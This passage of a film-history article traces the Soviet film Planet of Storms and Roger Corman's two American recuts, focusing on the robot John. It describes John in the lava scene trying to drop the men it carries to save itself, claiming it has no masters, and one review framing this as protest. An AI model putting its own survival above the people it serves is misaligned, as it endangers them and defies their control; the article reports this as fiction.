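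These examples suggest that robots that killed people tended to belong to foreign capitalists or soldiers, while stories about robots causing milder trouble could be set in the Soviet Union. A few well-known works aren't enough to show how common this was. Anton Pervushin's chapter in *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection on how different cultures picture intelligent machines, is titled "The Evil Robot and the Funny Robot". John fits both descriptions, and it becomes dangerous without anyone telling it to do harm.

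Later robots in Soviet films and television were Soviet, and often friendlier than John. The musical *The Adventures of Elektronik* (1979) is about a robot boy, and Grablevsky (2026) considers its characters' optimism about technology the most Soviet thing about it. In the children's television series *Visitor from the Future* (1985), the robot Werther looks after the collection at a Moscow institute in 2084. Its colleagues find it as pedantic as Bobrov must have found John, but it breaks the rules to let a boy from the past see the future city. In the final battle with space pirates, it sacrifices itself so that the children can escape.

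## What did Roger Corman's American versions do with John?

Corman produced two recuts of Planet of Storms. His directors re-edited and redubbed the Soviet film and added scenes. Both recuts include John and its death in the lava, but the directors changed what the robot says, the tune it plays and, in the second recut, what happens to its body.

### How Corman got the film

According to Kaminskij, Corman bought the rights in 1962, on a side trip to Moscow after the Pula Film Festival in Yugoslavia. Film Threat's *THE BOOTLEG FILES* (2006) instead says he happened upon a London cinema showing a British dub, *Cosmonauts on Venus*. It adds that the dub played briefly in the United States before he decided to Americanize the film. AllMovie dates the purchase to three years after the film came out.

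The Moscow account is the best supported, because Corman describes the visit in his memoirs. Mosfilm invited him to shoot a film there, and he suggested science fiction set in the distant future. A censor warned him that many Soviet directors had failed to show the future "the way it is going to be", and that a capitalist education might make it even harder to predict. The London story may be partly true, since SF Encyclopedia lists *Cosmonauts on Venus* as an alternative title, and Corman could have seen the dub on another trip. The three years AllMovie gives may be the gap between the Soviet film and the first recut.

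Harvard Film Archive's *Queen of Blood* (2007) says that Corman "pirated" the film. But in a 2003 interview quoted in Electric Sheep's *Roger Corman* (2013), Corman said he bought the American rights to several Soviet films. He praised their big budgets and "tremendous special effects", and said he had told the Russians he would have to cut the anti-American propaganda.

That description fits *The Sky Is Calling* better than Planet of Storms. The young Francis Ford Coppola recut *The Sky Is Calling* for Corman as *Battle Beyond the Sun* (1962). Klushantsev, who made Planet of Storms, worked at a poor studio, and the one American in his film travels with the Soviet crew instead of racing them. But his effects looked expensive beside the rubber suits and wobbly flying saucers of Corman's own 1950s films. Kaminskij explains that such footage was easy to reuse because the politics were mostly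 in the soundtrack, so a producer could discard that and write a new story to go with the pictures. Midnight Only's *Queen of Blood (1966)* points out that Americans had almost no way to see the originals, so few would notice.

### Voyage to the Prehistoric Planet (1965)

Corman gave the first recut to Curtis Harrington, who signed it "John Sebastian" after Johann Sebastian Bach. The story now takes place in 2020. Basil Rathbone, famous as Sherlock Holmes, plays Professor Hartman, who directs the expedition from a station called Lunar 7. Faith Domergue plays Marsha Evans, who replaces Masha. Kaminskij reports that Masha seemed "too Russian" for American audiences. The change removed her dance in zero gravity, one of Klushantsev's best effects. Harrington shot Rathbone's and Domergue's scenes while making *Queen of Blood*, another science fiction film for Corman, and B&S About Movies' *CURTIS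 HARRINGTON WEEK* (2022) says they took half a day. Domergue mostly talks into a radio and never shares a shot with anyone.

Jessen (2015), in *Voyage to the Prehistoric Planet*, counts about four minutes of Rathbone and nearly seven of Domergue, and estimates that 90% of the film is Soviet footage. Moria Reviews' *Voyage to the Prehistoric Planet (1965)* puts it above 95%. Jessen's timings imply some 63 minutes of Soviet footage, or about 85% of a 74-minute film. The Soviet film runs for about 83 minutes, so Harrington must have cut roughly 20 minutes of it.

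He also hid where the footage came from. Vershinin became Brendan Lockhart, Bobrov became Hans Walters, Alyosha became Andre Ferneau and Shcherba became Allen Sherman. The credits gave several of the Soviet actors invented names. Kern and John kept their names, which were already English, but the change still affected John, who went from being an American machine among Soviet cosmonauts in Planet of Storms to just part of a Western crew's equipment in the recut. The reviewer in Million Monkey Theater's *Voyage to the Prehistoric Planet (1965)* knew that the source was Soviet but guessed that the original robot was called Ivan.

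Jessen says the film went straight to television. Film Threat mentions a brief theatrical run in August 1965, but the television release also dates from that month, so Film Threat may have confused the two.

### John's new lines

In Planet of Storms, John works out the landing plan and proposes leaving itself behind. In Jessen's summary of the recut, Marsha asks Lunar 7 to let the others land while she stays in orbit, and Lunar 7 agrees. Million Monkey Theater describes only "convoluted discussions" between the crews. Neither summary mentions a calculation by John, so Harrington probably cut or rewrote the scene. If so, viewers of the recut don't see John's offer to sacrifice itself, which comes before its attempt to sacrifice the men.

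The reply about having no masters is probably gone too. Reviewers of the recuts describe John's radio conversations as purely practical. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek says the English dialogue in the first recut does more to match the Russian actors' lip movements than to make sense. That constraint hardly applied to John, a metal robot voiced in English by John Bix, so the writer was fairly free to change its lines and seems to have made it a plainer character. Watching the films side by side would confirm this, and both recuts are free online.

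John remains helpful. According to Avian Gamer's *Voyage to the Prehistoric Planet* (2024), the robot takes the two sick men to a cave and treats them. A simple flute melody replaces its swing tune at the bridge, and Ronald Stein's music for the 1960 film *Dinosaurus!* replaces the Soviet score. John also makes electronic noises when it speaks, which Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek identifies as the sounds of the bridge computers in *Star Trek*.

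Both directors reused the Soviet footage of the lava scene but gave John new reasons for its behavior. In the first recut, according to Million Monkey Theater, John announces that its systems will fail completely unless it gets out of the lava soon. It decides to "lighten the load" to walk faster and starts pulling one man off. The other man opens a panel in its head and tears out wires until it stops. In the second recut, according to Washington State University's *Voyage to the Planet of Prehistoric Women*, John announces when the temperature reaches 500 degrees that its programming requires it to eliminate excess weight.

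| | Planet of Storms (1962) | First recut (1965) | Second recut (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the landing comes about | John calculates a plan for both crews | Lunar 7 gives permission | Two men and John land first; a rescue crew follows |
| What John says in the lava | "Excess weight" or "drop the cargo", depending on the viewer | Its systems are failing and it must "lighten the load" | It has been programmed to eliminate excess weight |
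| What this suggests | Probably a self-protection mechanism | A calculation about how to get out | A built-in rule |

In Moria Reviews' reading, the 1965 John wants to drop only one man. If so, its plan is partly defensible, because a robot that collapses in the lava would probably kill both passengers, while one with a lighter load might get the other man across. The plan would still break Asimov's First Law, and no reviewer reports John making this argument. In the second recut, John blames its programming, which shifts responsibility towards Kern, its inventor.

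These lines are weak evidence about the Soviet John because they come from American scripts. They may also have affected how people remember the original. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek quotes "excess weight" from the Soviet film, but its writer grew up watching the recuts, so the phrase could be a memory of the English dialogue. "Drop the cargo", from the Russian-language notes, is more reliable evidence of what John says.

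io9's *The Final Terrible Hack Of Robot John* takes the robot's side in the 1965 version, saying that John "gets ordered to commit suicide" and loses its free will when it protests. The order is certainly dangerous for John, but its protest consists of trying to drop a man into lava.

### Voyage to the Planet of Prehistoric Women (1968)

The people involved in the first recut were not happy with it, according to Kaminskij, so Corman commissioned another from Peter Bogdanovich. In Bogdanovich's account, which Corman printed in his memoirs, Corman offered him $6,000 for two jobs, a film with Boris Karloff and this one. Corman said the Soviet film had spectacular effects but no women, and told him to go to Leo Carrillo beach in California, which would match the Black Sea, and "Shoot women." Bogdanovich hired "just a bunch of stoned kids" and dressed them as mermaids with seashells over their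 breasts. Mamie Van Doren, a star of 1950s B-movies, played their leader.

Swampflix's *When Corman Taught Bogdanovich How to Mine the Past* says that the distributor, American International Pictures, refused to take the film without attractive women. Jessen cites a biographer of Van Doren who says the distributor made the same objection before the first recut. The Soviet film already had a woman, Masha, though her part is fairly small. Bogdanovich then removed both Masha and her replacement, and "Marsha" became the name of mission control.

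He directed as "Derek Thomas" and narrated the film as Andre (Alyosha in the Soviet film), looking back on the voyage. The women communicate by telepathy, which saved him from matching dialogue to their lips. They never meet the men, but their scenes change the meaning of the Soviet footage. They worship Tera, the flying reptile that the hovercar crew shoots. To avenge it, they pray at a pit and set off the volcano, so in this version they cause the lava flow that destroys John. Next they pray for a flood, but the rocket gets away. They conclude that the invaders have a stronger god, so they stone Tera's statue and put John's burnt body in its place.

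John is a strange thing to worship. It told Bobrov that it had no masters, and it died in the lava trying to save itself at the expense of two men. The women don't know what it did there, and worship it as a relic of the powerful invaders.

The ending also returns to the Soviet film's interest in ancient visitors. In the original campfire scene, Vershinin wonders whether the cosmonauts' helmets might make them look like gods to the Venusians. In the second recut, the men suppose that they must seem like "some kind of monsters". The Venusians then mistake a visitor's machine for a god, much as believers in ancient astronauts think people on Earth once did. Bogdanovich may not have intended the parallel, since he was mainly trying to fit women into a finished film. According to IMDb, he also dropped the Soviet film's last shot, the reflection of a Venusian woman.

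The new scenes needed a burnt John. *Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek* credits Wah Chang, a prop maker on the original *Star Trek*, with making cheap copies of the robot and the reptile, but cites no evidence. The short credit list on the Washington State University page names a costume maker, Maureen of Hollywood, but not Chang. The claim about Chang is plausible but unconfirmed.

The film's release is also uncertain. Kaminskij says it reached cinemas on New Year's Eve 1968, while the This Week's Movie article *Voyage to the Prehistoric Planet* says it went straight to television. Kaminskij probably means December 31, 1967, because he also puts the film before *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which opened in April 1968. That would explain why some writers date the film to 1967.

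### Is Planet of Storms in Queen of Blood?

*Queen of Blood* (1966) is about astronauts who rescue a green-skinned alien and discover that she drinks blood. Harvard Film Archive, Moria Reviews and Jessen say that Harrington used footage from *Planet of Storms* in it. Kaminskij and Electric Sheep name two other Soviet films as sources, *The Sky Is Calling* and *A Dream Come True* (1963).

The second answer is almost certainly right. Erickson, who has seen *A Dream Come True*, describes in *Queen of Blood* (2015) how Harrington built a new story around its effects scenes, including an alien ship that crashes on Mars. Harrington also had the Soviet space helmets copied so that his actors would match the footage. TCM's *Queen of Blood* also connects the script with that film. In BAMPFA's *Queen of Blood*, Harrington recalls writing the screenplay around "spectacular Russian footage of spaceships"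 and shooting it in seven and a half days for $65,000. None of the writers who name *Planet of Storms* identifies a shot from it. The two Soviet films are easy to confuse here because Harrington filmed *Queen of Blood* alongside the first recut, with Rathbone on the same set in the same costume.

### Cannibalism or a second life?

The British director Alex Cox, writing in the *Guardian* in 2011, called the first recut "an act of cinematic cannibalism". The encyclopedia entry *Voyage to the Planet of Prehistoric Women* quotes him calling the second "equally classic", which sounds ironic. Harrington, who made the first recut, told the magazine *Psychotronic Video* that it "was not even a film", and in another interview he disavowed any connection with it beyond shooting the Rathbone scenes. He was happy to put his name on *Queen of Blood*, so he did not object to reusing Soviet footage as such.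 He had written a new story for that film, whereas the first recut was mostly Klushantsev's work with the credits changed.

Film Threat blames both countries, comparing the Soviet footage to the work of Ed Wood, a director notorious for bad films. But its reviewer had not seen the original and judged it from a faded copy of the recut. Moria Reviews, which has compared the original with the recut, finds the Soviet footage grander than almost any English-language science fiction film of the time.

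Opinions of the second recut vary more. Erickson calls it a "fairly forgettable turnip", while 366 Weird Movies' *CAPSULE* finds the women's scenes "legitimately dreamlike". In *Voyage to the Planet of Prehistoric Women (1968)*, Sindelar (2007) thinks the Soviet material saves the film from being useless and singles out the robot in the lava. Kaminskij credits Bogdanovich with keeping the eerie voice of Venus, which Harrington had largely replaced.

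The recuts also kept John on American screens for decades. The first was shown regularly on late-night television, and cheap copies circulated on video. A blogger at Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek saw both recuts as a child but did not find the Russian-language original until his late thirties, through a specialist video dealer. Harvard Film Archive showed a subtitled print of the original in 2006, and the British Film Institute screened it in 2011. By 2013 the original was available on American DVD. Electric Sheep found it far more memorable than the recuts, but still congratulated Corman on bringing its images to a wider audience.

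Those images could leave a misleading impression of John. In the 2011 blog post *Planeta Bur*, an American viewer recalls crying as a small boy in the early 1970s when the robot died carrying two astronauts to safety. When he watched the second recut as an adult, he discovered that John had tried to throw them off.
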